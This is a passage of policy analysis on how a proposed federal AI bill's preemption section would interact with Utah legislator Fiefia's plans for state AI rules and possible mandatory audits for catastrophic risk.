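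Fiefia told the December panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 divides authority in a similar way. But he opposed broad preemption and criticized a three-year ban on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith attributes that ban to the FRONTIER Act, but the July text has no time limit, so Fiefia may have meant the June draft or a provision in the revision.

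Keith also reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce his legislation in the coming session, and that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits. The July version of section 9 would bar Utah from requiring audits for catastrophic risk, but Congress is unlikely to pass any version before Utah's session ends in early March. Utah legislators will probably have to vote without knowing how much of a new state law Congress would preempt.
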